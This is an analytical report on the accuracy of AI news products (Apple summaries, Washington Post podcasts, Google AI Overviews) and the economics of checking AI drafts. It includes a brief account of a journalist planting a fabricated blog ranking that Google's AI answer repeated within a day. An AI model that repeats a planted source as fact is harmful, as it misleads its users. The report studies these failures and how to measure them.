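By 16 January 2025, more than a month after the Mangione alert, Apple had decided to suspend summaries for news and entertainment apps. Gizmodo's *Apple's Notifications Summaries Were So Bad It's Just Turning Them Off* (2025) reports that Apple turned them off in a test version of its iPhone software and put the remaining summaries in italics. Because the change came in a software update, it presumably reached each phone only when the owner installed the update. A company can act faster if it can turn a feature off remotely.

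#### The return in iOS 26

News summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26. Users can now turn summaries on or off separately for news and entertainment, messages and social media, and everything else. Anyone who turns on the news category sees a red notice that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. News summaries always carry the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". The first time one appears, it includes a button to turn them off for that app, as 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* shows.

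The BBC had asked Apple not to bring the feature back. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* points to a problem that a warning can't fix. Alerts are already very short, and the model has to shorten them further without seeing the article. One summary from the test version read "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". Each part apparently came from a real alert, but a reader could learn almost nothing from the summary.

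Nobody seems to have published an error rate for news summaries since they returned. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, the writer recalls about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps in iOS 18 and none in iOS 26, and found no reports of new controversies after a month. This is mildly encouraging, but one person's alerts are a tiny sample. The lack of reports is also weak evidence, because few readers compare a summary with the article, and someone who reads a plausible false headline has no reason to report it.

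In *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the research group AI Forensics tested Apple's on-device model on deliberately ambiguous texts. In 900 social scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of these inventions followed a stereotype. In another 70,000 texts, a pronoun could refer to a person in more than one profession. The model's summaries linked the pronoun to one profession in 77% of cases, although the text didn't say which was right.

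These failures of faithfulness resemble the Nadal mistake, in which the model attached a fact to the wrong person. But most news alerts are clearer than texts written to be ambiguous, so 15% is not an estimate of how many alerts are wrong. The size of Apple's model doesn't fully explain the errors, because a Google model about a third as large invented associations in only 6% of the same scenarios.

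### The Washington Post's personalised podcasts

Unlike Apple, which was summarising other companies' journalism, The Washington Post had its own journalism and editors to draw on when it launched "Your Personal Podcast" in its app on 10 December 2025. Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* describes how the podcast works. The software picks about four stories based on a person's reading and listening history, and two synthetic hosts discuss each for less than two minutes. Listeners can change the topics, hosts and length, and the episode is updated during the day as news comes in.

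In *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025), the Post's head of product, Bailey Kattleman, says that one language model turns each story into a short script and a second checks the script for accuracy. The software then joins the scripts, and a synthetic voice reads them. A note in the app advises listeners to "verify information" against the source material.

*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that Post staff found invented quotations, misattributed quotations and mispronounced names within 48 hours of the podcasts' launch. In some episodes, the hosts presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. The head of standards, Karen Pensiero, told colleagues that the errors were "frustrating for all of us".

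#### The tests before launch

The company had already seen such problems in testing. *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025) describes an internal review in which testers marked each script as publishable or not. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. The review concluded that more small changes to the model's instructions probably wouldn't help much and might create new risks. The product team recommended launching anyway, with a label, and working through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

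The failure rates overstate how many scripts contained false statements. The company told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, to get the fullest possible list of problems, and a script could presumably also fail for its tone or an awkward phrase. Even if half of the failures were due only to caution, between 34% and 42% of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. It isn't clear whether the second model had checked these scripts before the testers saw them, but if it had, it filtered them poorly.

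The review was careful enough to find the problem but had no power to stop the launch. If the company had agreed beforehand to launch only when, say, 95% of scripts passed, the result would have determined whether it launched.

#### The company's defence

The Post stood by the podcasts. A spokesperson told TheWrap, in *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, that digital products normally go through a beta stage (a public trial of an unfinished version) and launch fully only if customers like them. The app clearly labeled the podcasts as a beta. The company's chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla, had explained this approach in general terms in an interview on The Rebooting Show, *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy*. He said that people from technology companies are used to experiments, and that for them "getting something slightly wrong is not the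 end of the world".

This argument has some merit. Listeners differ in ways that a laboratory test can't fully reproduce, and a senior product manager at a rival publisher told Tani that users often ask for personalisation. A small trial with volunteers would have been easy to defend.

But the Post offered the trial podcasts to every registered user of its app, put them in the app's top section and planned to promote them with notifications. Kattleman said the company would judge them by how often people came back and how much they listened. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a listener who enjoys an episode with an invented quotation will probably come back. The Post's union, noting that the paper corrects errors in its articles, asked why it should support technology held to a "different, lower standard".

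The Post might also have been able to have an editor approve each item once for all listeners, as suggested earlier for personalised briefings. Checking 60 scripts a day at five minutes each would take five hours. A chatty pair of hosts and a formal pair may need different wording, but the Post could have offered fewer styles.

In early 2026 the Post laid off more than 300 of its 800 newsroom staff, according to Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs*. It cut nearly all of its audio team and cancelled its main human-made podcast. The Post was still experimenting with its personalised podcasts in May, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026). There doesn't seem to be a later public account of whether they have left beta, or of how many scripts would pass the same test now.

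### Google's AI Overviews

The Post might have solved its problem by approving each script once, but Google could not do the same for its AI Overviews, because people can ask its search engine almost anything. A version of Google's Gemini model writes the overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results with links to the pages they are supposedly based on. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that more than 2 billion people see them.

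#### Oumi's tests

At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested the overviews twice with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have one correct answer. Its software entered 4,326 questions into Google and saved the overviews and the passages they linked to. Oumi used one language model to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, and another, which it had built itself, to judge whether the linked passages supported each claim in the overview.

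| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews that answered correctly | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers not fully supported by their links | 37% | 56% |

The overviews became more accurate, but their links became less useful for checking them. In February, only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, so it could give the right year and still get an extra detail wrong.

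The wrong answers show that good sources are not enough. Google was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It answered that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's own list of members, which includes him. It also gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, citing a Facebook post without the date, a vague travel blog and a Wikipedia page that listed both years.

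#### Google's objections

Google said that the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes the test harder than everyday searching. The study also didn't compare the overviews with ordinary results, and somebody who reads the first few web pages may end up with the wrong answer too.

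Oumi replied that using Google's own corrected version of the test makes little difference, since Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3 percentage points of each other. That is a reasonable response to the complaint that the benchmark contains wrong answers. Such errors also can't easily explain the change between October and February, because both rounds used the same questions. Google's second objection is stronger, and it means the 9% figure can't be taken as the share of all overviews that are false.

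A widely repeated estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour seems to multiply Google's 5 trillion yearly searches by Oumi's error rate, as if every search produced an AI overview. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches. At that rate, the estimate falls to about 7 million an hour, but it still relies on Oumi's error rate, which comes from unusually hard questions. The true number is probably very large, but neither calculation measures it.

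#### How many claims have support

The rise from 37% to 56% comes from comparing overviews with their links, so it doesn't depend much on the answers in SimpleQA. But Oumi's model was given only the passages that Google's links highlighted, so it would have counted a claim as unsupported if the support was elsewhere on the page. Staff checked the model by hand on a sample that included only 25 accurate overviews. Oumi also sells tools for building such checkers.

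Xu and colleagues compared claims with the full text of the cited pages and got a much better result.

| | Oumi, February 2026 | Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Hard factual questions | Trending searches in 19 subjects |
| Text compared | Highlighted passages | Whole cited pages |
| Claims with support | 67% | 89% |

Of the 98,020 claims that Xu and colleagues checked, the sources contradicted 2.7%, disagreed with each other about 1.4%, and didn't mention 7.0%. Some of that 7.0% may have been supported by pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which Google often cites but the researchers left out. Their checker's verdicts matched people's in 98 of 100 cases.

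The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Overviews in the second study contained about 13 claims on average. If the 11% of claims that were unsupported were spread randomly, nearly four in five overviews would contain at least one. Unsupported claims probably cluster, so the real share should be lower, but it could easily be half. Readers will therefore often be unable to verify an entire overview through its links, even though most of its claims are supported.

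#### Limits on topics and sources

In January 2026, Google removed some of its AI health summaries after the Guardian reported on misleading health advice in AI Overviews. For searches like these, Google can easily show the ordinary results instead, without first fixing the underlying problem with the model.

The removal was narrow, and two to three months later Xu and colleagues still got an overview for 26.6% of trending health searches, almost twice the rate for all subjects. Google seems more cautious about politics, where the rate was 7.5%. It says it holds overviews back on fast-changing topics, but on the day of the Artemis II moon launch they appeared for 32.1% of searches. Some of those searches may have been about settled facts, such as the names of the crew. Google doesn't publish its rules, so outsiders can only infer them from such counts. Gaps in Google's restrictions can matter.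 *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) reports on research that found this effect.

The benefit of limiting which sources a model can use is harder to judge. The sites that the overviews cited averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. But Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the quality of a source and whether the overview represented it faithfully, so choosing better sites reduces errors that come from bad pages but does little to stop a model from misrepresenting good ones.

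Someone can also plant a false source. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's answer repeated the ranking. Google said most such examples involved searches that people wouldn't realistically make. That is probably true of a search for hot-dog-eating journalists, but there may also be only one page about an obscure company or a little-known person, and someone with a motive to lie may have written it.

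### Whether warnings change what readers do

All three companies tell people that the text may be wrong. The line under an AI Overview reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." This warning reduces harm only if readers notice it, decide to check, find evidence and change their minds. Most research covers only some of these steps.

No public experiment seems to have tested how the Post's note, Apple's red notice or Google's line affects the people who use those products. Studies of similar warnings have had mixed results. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people true and hallucinated answers, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The warning made people better at recognising hallucinations and had no significant effect on how truthful the accurate answers seemed. In the experiment on AI as a source described earlier, a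 warning reduced people's general trust but not the influence of particular false statements. Both studies measured opinions or reasoning, and neither shows that a warning makes people look anything up.

Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches without any click by a third. Participants were no more satisfied with their searches. The experiment compared pages with and without overviews, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the warning to double-check, and people might have clicked even less without it. But a fall that large would be surprising if most readers followed the warning.

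Showing people contrary evidence may work better than asking them to find it. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read in the overview that there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi noticed the mistake because a headline about Hogan's death appeared directly below. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the finding that reviewers who saw source paragraphs caught more errors than those who read a model's explanation.

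The companies could settle much of this themselves. Google could show different versions of the line to random groups of users and count how many open a source, and the Post could do the same with its note and count how many listeners open the original article. The Decoder points out that Google has not released its own figures on how overviews affect clicks.

### Whether a warning moves the work onto readers

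Critics say such warnings make readers do checking that is the publisher's responsibility. The publisher has the source material and the staff, and can correct an error once for everybody. If 50,000 listeners each spent two minutes checking one quotation, they would spend about 1,700 hours in total. A general warning applies equally to true and false sentences, so it doesn't help readers find the errors. Someone listening in a car can't open a link, and the pages linked from AI Overviews often don't contain the whole answer. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" asks Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis.

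Companies can reply that readers have always had to check important information. Pratik Verma, who runs an AI software company, told the Times that people should never trust a single source. An ordinary web page can also be wrong without any warning. A warning lets people decide whether a quick, imperfect answer is good enough. It often is, for example when someone wants to know roughly how long to boil an egg. Removing every product that makes mistakes would also remove many correct answers, and the people who lost them might turn to something worse.

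The reply works best when the reader has chosen the product, the possible harm is slight, and checking takes a few seconds. Apple meets the first condition by letting users choose news summaries separately, and labelling the summaries is more honest than letting readers think the BBC wrote them. The reply is much weaker for the Post's podcasts. The company knew that most scripts had failed its own test, but didn't tell listeners this in its note to "verify information." A more useful warning would have stated how often testers found a script unfit to publish, though few companies would launch a product with such a warning.

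A warning can be fair to readers, but it doesn't replace the other controls. In a product that nobody reviews, it should cover the errors that remain after the company has tested and filtered the text and removed the subjects the product handles badly. Courts may take a similar view. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*), so a publisher can't count on telling readers to double-check as a defence.

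## Weighing checking time against the cost of errors

A publisher that wants to do more than print a warning has to spend staff time on checking. Checking every line is worthwhile when the chance that a draft contains an error, multiplied by the harm of publishing that error, is greater than the effort of the check. Harm and effort have to be measured in the same unit, and minutes of work are usually the easiest.

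*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a one-page brief with nine financial figures. Looking up each figure in a company's filing takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27. An error that reaches the client takes 10 hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. Checking all nine figures therefore saves time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. Below that break-even rate, correcting the occasional mistake takes less time than checking every draft.

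This simple version assumes that a full check finds every error and that fixing one takes no time. If the check found only 80% of errors and each took 10 minutes to fix, the break-even rate would rise to 5.7% (27 ÷ (0.8 × 590)). The time lost to each uncaught error has a much larger effect. At 60 minutes per error, the simple break-even rate is 45%, and at 10,000 minutes it is 0.27%.

### An experiment with an AI reviewer

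Lijo tested how a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, behaves as a reviewer when it faces these costs. No people took part, so the results don't directly show how editors behave.

A smaller Claude model wrote the briefs from quarterly reports that American companies had filed since July 2026. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs, such as a number from the wrong quarter or the wrong company. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each error it missed.

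When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, but none without any. The first lookup was the most useful because the reviewer often picked a figure that looked wrong, and so found the planted error about twice as often as a random choice would have.

These catch rates make it possible to work out the average cost per draft, in minutes, including the cost of errors that escape.

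| Drafts with an error | No lookups | One lookup | Three lookups | Nine lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 11 | 15 | 27 |
| 5% | 30 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| 10% | 60 | 44 | 40 | 27 |
| 30% | 180 | 125 | 103 | 27 |

At a 5% error rate, one well-chosen lookup takes less total time, counting both checking and the time lost to errors, than a full check or no check. Each catch rate comes from only 25 defective drafts, so differences of a few minutes mean little. But the table suggests that an editor without time for a full check should look up the most doubtful figure.

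When the reviewer could choose how much to check, it looked up either nothing or all nine lines in 96% of reviews. It mostly decided by doing the arithmetic in its instructions. When Lijo truthfully told it that 2% of drafts had an error, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. When the figure was 5%, it checked everything about half the time, and at 10% or more it always checked everything.

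#### What happens when the reviewer trusts the draft too much

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, but told it that the rate was 3%. When it had known the true rate, the reviewer had caught all 12 wrong figures. Now it made about 7 fewer lookups per draft and missed 9 of the 12. By the time values in its instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and added 135 minutes of damage.

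In another version, Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

People may react differently, but newsrooms do receive such assurances. McClatchy told its journalists that its rewriting tool doesn't invent facts, which amounts to saying that the error rate is zero.

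A publisher can replace such assurances with its own count of errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even rate, it needs to fully check a run of drafts and find no errors. The number of drafts required is roughly 3 divided by the break-even rate, or about 67 for a rate of 4.5%. For text that could do serious harm, where the rate is 0.27%, it is more than 1,100, so a publisher would rarely have grounds to stop checking.

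In one case in the experiment, review was a waste. The smaller Claude model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its true error rate below about 2%. The reviewer checked every line of 20 of these drafts and corrected nothing. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger one write the brief alone.

#### Why better drafts may not mean fewer published errors

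Lijo also models a reviewer who searches a draft for as long as searching is worthwhile. Suppose it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error if there is one, 10 minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with it if the reviewer misses it. Each minute of searching without success makes it less likely that an error remains. The reviewer should stop once that chance has fallen to about 0.85% (5 ÷ (600 − 10)), because another minute of searching would then take more time than it saves on average.

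If 15% of drafts start with an error, it takes about 14 minutes of checking to reach the point where only 0.85% still have one. If a better model cuts the starting rate to 1.5%, it takes about 3 minutes. The better model saves 11 minutes, but the published text is no more accurate. As long as checking stops at this point, published errors fall only once the model's own error rate drops below 0.85%.

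Quicker checking reduces the number of errors that remain. If the reviewer could find an error in half the time, it would be worth searching until only about 0.42% of drafts still had one. In this model, putting the source next to the draft can improve accuracy more than buying a better writing tool. The result assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate and that a draft has at most one important error. The experiment couldn't test this result because nine lookups were enough to find every planted error.

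Editors at the publisher Mediahuis changed about 30% of an AI tool's output before the company trained the model on 150 of its own examples, and 8% afterward, according to Mediahuis' *Effective AI stop prompting start training*. That probably saved a good deal of work, but it doesn't show that fewer errors reached readers. Some of the drop could come from editors trusting the tool more.

### A newsroom example

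A publisher can use the same arithmetic to compare ways of producing a story. Suppose a reporter takes 60 minutes to write a short news story by hand. A model can draft it in 5 minutes, and an editor takes 25 minutes to review the draft. After review, 2% of stories still contain an error, and each error counts as 600 lost minutes. The average total is then 42 minutes per story (5 + 25 + 0.02 × 600). Without the review, 15% of stories contain an error, and the average total is 95 minutes (5 + 0.15 × 600). These numbers are invented, and a publisher would have to substitute its own.

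The 60-minute total excludes errors in human-written stories. If 1% of those stories contain an error, the total is 66 minutes. The next table changes only the cost of an error.

| Cost of one published error | By hand | AI draft, reviewed | AI draft, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 | 30 | 7 |
| 600 minutes | 66 | 42 | 95 |
| 10,000 minutes (about four working weeks) | 160 | 230 | 1,505 |

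Each of the three methods takes the least total time in one row. Reviewing AI drafts saves time overall once an error loses more than about 190 minutes, and writing by hand takes the least time above 3,000 minutes. Lijo calls the 3,000-minute threshold the *break-even defect cost*, which is the time saved per item (30 minutes) divided by the extra errors per item (0.01). If reviewed AI drafts had no more errors than handwritten stories, they would take less total time than writing by hand, however much time an error lost.

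In the original example, doubling review time to 50 minutes would raise the total for the reviewed AI draft to 67 minutes, slightly more than for writing by hand. Doubling the escape rate or the cost of an error would raise it only to 54. But review time probably varies by a factor of about five between short stories, while the cost of an error can vary by a factor of a thousand. Publishers are also least likely to have measured the cost of an error, so that assumption deserves the most concern.

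Review time also limits how much a tool can speed up the whole job. In the example, even a perfect, instant draft would need 25 minutes of review, so the work could go at most 2.4 times faster. Lijo applies this reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, where an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's version. If every output gets that review, the work can go at most about 3.7 times faster.

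Lijo re-analyses an experiment that measured both time and errors among management consultants. On a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer led to less than about 47 minutes of lost time. A current model would probably do better on the task than GPT-4, which is old, but few newsrooms have published a comparison as complete as this.

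### How fast newsrooms say they work

Most newsroom figures on speed come from the company that uses the tool, and they rarely include an error rate.

#### Reuters

Reuters uses a tool called Fact Genie to read press releases and suggest alerts for its financial clients. The agency's speed editor, Chris Peters, said in an interview that the tool scans a document in under five seconds and that the first alert often goes out within six (Gupta, 2025, *From lab to newsroom*). A journalist reviews the suggestion and decides whether to publish it. If the scan takes most of the five seconds, the journalist has a second or two for that review, which may be enough to confirm one highlighted number but not to read the release.

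Six seconds seems to be the time in good cases, because a product manager in the same interview said that one of the models took 10 seconds to generate alerts. *Balancing Automation and Accuracy* (Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) gives publication times of 6 to 8 seconds, but it relies on public documents and industry reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the company's figure.

Peters also said that 250 to 300 journalists publish about 100,000 business alerts a month. That is roughly 17 each per working day, so journalists are short of time mainly in the seconds after a company announces something. Reuters could recheck alerts in the quieter minutes afterwards.

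According to the interview, Reuters' parent company also built a tool to write synopses and expected it to save time. Junior editors worked faster with it, but senior editors took longer because they examined the model's choices and reread the original text. It's unclear from the interview whose synopses had fewer errors. The junior editors may have been better suited to the tool, or they may have saved time by checking less.

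#### The BBC

The BBC's tool, Style Assist, rewrites stories from local reporters in the corporation's house style. Jalalian Ebrahimi's study says it cut rewriting from 30 minutes to under 5. *Accuracy, trust, and style* (Cooper, 2025), a post by a producer in the BBC's research department, says that rewriting by hand can take around half an hour, but gives no time for the new process. A later article, *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026), says only that the tool "is designed to cut that time down substantially". The figure of under 5 minutes is therefore best treated as unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether it includes the journalist's review, which the BBC requires before publication.

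To measure accuracy, the BBC had independent assessors check whether the source supported each claim in 2,400 AI-written sentences. Cooper doesn't give the results, which would be more useful to other publishers than knowing how much time was saved.

Some teams have found that AI drafts save no time. Carnegie Mellon University's *Fine-Tuning Generative AI for Content Creation* (2024) describes an editorial team at the university that spent hours editing AI drafts and thought this might have been more work than writing by hand. The team then built a custom version of the tool to get closer to its own style.

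#### Fortune, Quartz and others

Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the business magazine Fortune, often has an AI tool write an article from a press release or an analyst's note, then edits and publishes it. He produced more stories in six months than any of his colleagues did in a year, according to a Wall Street Journal profile quoted by Roush (2026) in *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI*. AI-assisted stories, most of them his, brought in nearly 20% of Fortune's web traffic in the second half of 2025. Fortune doesn't seem to have published a count of the errors in these stories.

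The business site Quartz is a more extreme case. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories*, counted at least 52 articles under one byline on 8 October 2026 and estimated the writer's output at about 20,000 words a day. Most of the site's AI-assisted articles seem to be rewrites of other outlets' reporting.

If one person did all of this in eight hours, they had about nine minutes per article, including the time to find the story, generate the text and publish it. The articles averaged nearly 400 words. People in the experiment by Irons and colleagues needed 33 seconds to judge an answer with the relevant source paragraphs in front of them. At that pace, if each article contained 20 claims worth checking, one article would take 11 minutes to check and all 52 would take nine and a half hours. Even a 12-hour day would allow only about 14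 minutes per article for everything.

Several people may work under a single byline, and Quartz may have other staff who check the copy. Hobson (2026) points out in *Quartz after the obituary* that publishing volume alone is weak evidence of how accurate the articles are. But the volume makes it unlikely that one person checked every claim in every article.

The Independent's chief executive, Christian Broughton, has said that editors who use its AI tools are "six times more economically productive". Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive* that no method accompanied the figure. "Economically productive" could refer to revenue per editor, in which case the figure does not measure how long a story takes to write or check.

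AI can save less time on very short items. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that the American news site tried using AI to write its 150-word news summaries, and an error got through despite the safeguards. If a tool saved 10 minutes on each summary and an error took 600 minutes to deal with, one extra error would cancel the time saved on 60 summaries.

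### What the calculation leaves out

Putting every cost into minutes makes the comparison possible, but it also hides some of the costs.

An error that a reader notices can also damage trust in the site, even if an editor corrects it in ten minutes. Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, says that technology companies can accept being right nine times out of ten. "But in journalism, all we really have is integrity," he says in TheWrap's article *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. The article also cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on news over the next 20 years, and only 10% expected a positive one. A publisher can't easily put a price on lost trust, partly because one notorious error may do more damage than a hundred small ones.

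The calculation also goes wrong when an error harms someone other than the publisher. A publisher that counts only its own time will treat a false accusation as a minor error if the person accused can't afford a lawyer or never sees the article. It would then do the least checking on stories about the people least able to complain. This is another reason to review every accusation against a named person, whatever the result of the calculation.

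The newsroom example also leaves out fatigue, because it assumes that an editor's last review of the day is as good as the first. In Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, Lichtenberg describes his work as "hyper-speed checking" between documents and says his brain sometimes gets tired. The Ars Technica reporter whose article contained false quotations was working from bed with a fever and rushing to finish, according to the reporter's statement in Aftermath's *Story about AI being mean gets pulled because journalist used AI*. If the escape rate in the example rose from 2% to 4% for the second half of each day, the average total would rise from 42 minutes to 48. A publisher could check whether this happens by comparing the errors it finds in morning and evening items.

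### The case for speed

Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi note that a 30-second delay in reporting a central bank's decision can also cost traders significant sums. Lichtenberg recalls that specialists at the financial news company Bloomberg could find a company's earnings per share in a press release in about five seconds. Software then cut this to a millisecond, and the specialists moved on to checking its output and looking for more information.

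The break-even rule should count the cost of delay as part of the cost of checking. A 27-minute check of a market alert takes up staff time and also makes clients wait, and their losses from waiting could easily exceed the cost of an occasional error. For such alerts, the only checks worth doing before publication are those that take seconds, such as the automatic comparison suggested earlier for earnings briefs. Financial markets also tend to expose a wrong number quickly. An error in a political or investigative story may go unnoticed for months or years, so there is less reason to check those stories so lightly.

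Reuters' chief technology officer, Mahesh Ramachandran, writes that "a fast wrong answer is worse than a slow right one" (Ramachandran, in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*). That is true if people act on the wrong answer, but a slow right answer can be worthless to a trader, and a late flood warning is dangerous even if it is accurate.

AI can also produce stories that nobody would otherwise have written. Ramachandran says an AI product launched in July 2025 has added more than 3,600 companies to Reuters' earnings coverage. The BBC-funded local reporters supply over 250 stories a day, and many go unused partly because rewriting them takes so long. In these cases, the alternative to an AI draft is often no story, so it is unfair to compare the draft only with a careful human-written one.

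Abu-Fadel describes a good example from the British publisher Reach. One of its AI tools found a line on page 33 of a planning document saying that a café would disappear when a mill was demolished, and drafted a 10-paragraph story. The story was useful journalism, and a busy reporter could easily have missed the line. But the woman who runs the café learned of the plan when she saw the story on Facebook, which suggests that nobody phoned her before publication. A call would have taken a few minutes and might have revealed a mistake in the document.

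Supporters also argue that these tools free journalists for better work. Lichtenberg says that using AI has pushed him towards more original reporting. The effect on accuracy depends on how the newsroom uses the saved time. In the earlier example, a journalist could spend an eight-hour day writing 8 stories by hand, with an average of 0.08 errors, or generating and reviewing 16 AI drafts, with an average of 0.32. Using all the saved time for more stories would therefore quadruple the number of published errors.

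It could instead use some of the 30 minutes saved per story for extra checking. If an error would lose 600 minutes, ten more minutes of checking would save as much time as they take only by cutting the escape rate from 2% to about 0.3%, which would be hard to achieve. If an error would lose 10,000 minutes, a cut from 2% to 1.9% would be enough. The saved time is therefore far more useful on the few stories where errors would do the most damage than spread evenly across all of them.

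## Finding and correcting errors after publication

Some false claims will get through any amount of checking, and a publisher needs to know roughly how many. The number of corrections it has issued is the easiest figure to find, but it is almost always too low, because an error leads to a correction only if somebody notices it, reports it and persuades an editor to publish a notice. Suppose a site publishes 100 false claims in a month. Readers notice 30 and report 10, and editors confirm 8. The editors add a notice to 6 and fix the other 2 without telling anyone, much as the Sacramento Bee removed its sentence about Eric Swalwell's accusers. The corrections page then lists 6 of the 100 errors.

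The number of corrections a site publishes can also change when its accuracy doesn't. A new button for reporting errors will raise it, and so will a more honest corrections editor, so a site with 40 corrections may be more accurate than one with none. A publisher has to look for errors itself to estimate its *escape rate*, the share of published items that contain a false claim.

### Auditing a random sample

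In a random audit, fact-checkers fully check a random sample of published items. The pool they sample from should include items that the site has since changed or deleted, and they should check the original wording. Otherwise the audit will miss errors that somebody has already found.

Suppose the checkers find no errors in 300 items. If the true escape rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean items would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. The publisher can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For error-free samples of more than about 30 items, dividing 3 by the number of items gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

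If the checkers instead find three faulty items in 300, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%.

These figures hold only if the checkers find every error in the items they read. If a test with planted errors shows that they find only 70%, an audit of 300 items that finds no errors puts the error rate below about 1.4%, not 1%.

As with conformal filtering, a low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one product. If only 30 of the 300 clean items are court reports, the error rate for court reports could still be as high as 10%, so each product needs its own sample. Checking 300 items at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, which is a lot for a small newsroom. The newsroom could instead check 25 a month and combine the results over a year, as long as the model and its instructions stay the same.

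### Comparing two reviewers

A publisher can also estimate how many errors its checkers missed by having two of them read the same items separately. Suppose Asha finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Ben found 10 of Asha's 20 errors, or half. If he is equally good at finding the errors that Asha missed, his 15 are about half of all the errors, so the total is about 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

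Together they found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10) out of an estimated 30, so about 5 remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Asha and Ben should record exactly where each error is, because knowing which errors they both found should make the estimate more precise. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), a statistical paper on inspectors who miss some defects, deals mainly with cases where this information is unavailable. An editor should also confirm each reported error before counting it, because false alarms distort the estimate.

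With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If Asha and Ben had found 8 errors in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be about 38, with 11 unfound.

The method fails more seriously if both reviewers miss the same kind of error. Suppose the items also contain 12 altered quotations, and neither Asha nor Ben listens to the recordings. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 42 and 17 errors remain. The problem is milder when both reviewers find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this often happens in public health and population surveys. Two editors trained in the same newsroom, or two language models, probably miss similar errors.

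The estimate can also be too high. If Asha concentrates on numbers and Ben on names, they may find only 3 of the same errors, and the formula gives a total of 100. Both should therefore check every kind of claim. A third person can look for errors that both tend to miss by checking a few items against evidence neither used, such as the recordings. Unless that check finds none, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

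### Bloomberg's AI summaries

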